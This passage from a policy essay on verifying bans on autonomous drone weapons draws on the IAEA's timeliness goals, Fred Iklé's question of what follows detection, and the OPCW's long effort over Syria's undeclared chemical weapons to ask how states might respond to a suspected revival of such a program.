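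To turn such drones into autonomous weapons, the army would have to train and test software that selects targets. But it might not need new drones or computers, so the last step could take only days or weeks.

Russia's autonomous Molniya drones give some idea of how much warning is realistic. Only about two months passed between the first reported tests in Zaporizhzhia and the fatal attack of July 2026. Russia had presumably worked on the software for some time before the tests without anyone noticing.

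If the last step takes two weeks, monitors have to react to an earlier one. The IAEA's timeliness goals are a precedent for this. They set how quickly the agency should detect that a state has diverted nuclear material. The goal is a year for natural uranium but about one month for highly enriched uranium, because a state could turn the latter into bomb parts within weeks. The agency does not wait for signs of a bomb. It reminded Tehran of its goal at the end of July 2025, when it had lost sight of Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

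The equivalent would be to watch states most closely when they own large numbers of drones with capable onboard computers, whether or not anything suggests a revival. Monitors could estimate the size of such a fleet from purchases and wreckage. Unlike the IAEA, they could not check every month that nothing had changed. By 2026 the list of states to watch would include many that have never had a cancelled program. A revival in those states could come with no useful warning, so their neighbours would have to prepare for it in advance.

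### Iklé's question

Suppose the monitors do notice in time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concedes that the mechanisms it proposes detect violations but do not enforce compliance by themselves. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers paid too little attention to this. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In January 1961 he put the problem as a question in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection – What?*

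Better monitoring cannot make up for a penalty that is too small. If a weapon is worth 100 to a state and the penalty for getting caught is 50, the state gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

Iklé did not expect much from world opinion because "memory is so short" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). He thought economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious violator but would be hard to sustain, since the injured country often has other interests it does not want to endanger. He therefore concentrated on military responses, which he divided into two kinds. A restorative response returns the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement, for instance by building the weapon it had given up. A punitive response goes further, with a military build-up that leaves the violator worse off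 than before.

Iklé considered restorative measures a poor deterrent because a state that expects nothing worse can cheat, keep its advantage if nobody notices, and end up on equal terms if somebody does.

For autonomous weapons, a restorative response could be unusually fast. A rival with a fleet of suitable drones could load its own targeting software within weeks, so the violator's advantage might be brief. This would weaken the temptation to cheat, but it would also encourage every state to keep such software ready, which would leave little of the agreement intact. A country without a drone fleet could not respond this way.

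Roberts reviewed the question forty years later and found that the tools had improved. Treaties now had their own compliance bodies, and the Security Council could impose sanctions. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions had helped bring its leaders to an agreement. But North Korea went on to test a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Roberts also pointed out that when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, which leaves the other members little reason to help punish it. He observed that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. A regional power that revived an autonomous drone program would probably benefit from the same indifference.

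The accuser must also persuade others. Iklé wanted evidence that would strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts writes that American allies had become sceptical by 2001, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some allies may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Such allies could easily dispute an estimate of 73% because it depends on how three signals are related.

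### What happened after detection in Syria

Syria's chemical weapons are the best recent test of Iklé's question, because inspectors reported for years that the government had not told them everything. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

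The agreement removed many weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

However, inspectors soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration. They have raised 26 issues since 2014, and OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) lists 19 as still open. The open issues involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

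The penalties were slow and mostly weak. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights and some other privileges, a penalty no member had received before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). By then Syria's declaration had been in doubt for about seven years. Russia, Syria's ally, had used its Security Council veto to end a joint investigation that named those responsible for attacks.

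Governments reacted much more strongly to the use of the weapons. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017 after a sarin attack, and a year later the United States, Britain and France struck suspected chemical weapons sites. States that suspected a revived drone program might likewise complain for years about contracts and test flights and act only after an attack.

Rebels overthrew the Assad government in December 2024, and the OPCW did not cause its fall. The new authorities have let inspectors in, and the OPCW now believes that more than 100 sites may have been involved in addition to the 26 that Syria declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them. They found two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army was investigating the disappearance.

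That month a team found dozens of undeclared munitions at several sites. Syria declared 42 aerial bombs, and inspectors verified their destruction in August, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report on a speech by the OPCW's director-general. In early November inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

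Inspectors had therefore been right that the declaration was incomplete, but for more than a decade they could not locate the bombs. Their long list of open issues was still useful, because they knew what to ask when a cooperative government took over. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as DW reported. Two months earlier, Syria had completed none of the steps originally required for this. The members seem to have decided that rewarding cooperation would achieve more than insisting on the old terms, and the discoveries since May support that decision.

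The OPCW has interviewed Syrian weapons experts and received at least 37 boxes of papers, and a new government could provide the same kinds of evidence about an autonomous drone program. Barrels that had decayed underground still contained a detectable chemical agent, but a ministry that erased its targeting software and the backups would leave no similar physical trace.

### Monitoring without penalties

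A government might reasonably see little point in accepting monitors if nothing happens when they find a violation. It would expose some of its own military secrets, with the risks that Coe and Vaynman describe, and its rival could still cheat without penalty.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures suggest that states would be hard to persuade to accept inspections for autonomous weapons in 2026, even if the technology were ready. They do not show that the unmonitored treaties failed, because the study counts provisions and not violations.

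The reply to Iklé is that detection has consequences even when no court or council punishes the violator. A state that learns a rival has revived its program can defend itself better. Jamming the radio link stops many remotely controlled drones, but it does little against a drone that needs no link. An army that knew its rival would soon field autonomous drones would spend less on jammers and more on guns, nets, interceptor drones and decoys that confuse target-recognition software. The rival would then gain less from its secret work, and if it expected this, it would have less reason to start. Nitze's standard does not require punishment either.

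This reply is convincing for a wealthy state that can pay for new defences, but much less so for a poor neighbour that cannot. It also depends on how reliable the warnings are. If about half of all alarms are false and every alarm leads the neighbours to arm, monitoring could start the arms race it was supposed to prevent.

The response should therefore depend on how sure the monitors are and how much harm a mistake would do. At 40% confidence, a government could sensibly ask questions, request a demonstration and buy decoys, all of which would be useful even if the suspicion were wrong. Sanctions or a rival autonomous weapon would be hard to justify on that evidence. But if a state can revive its program with a software update, a government that waits until it is 90% sure will probably learn of the revival from an attack.
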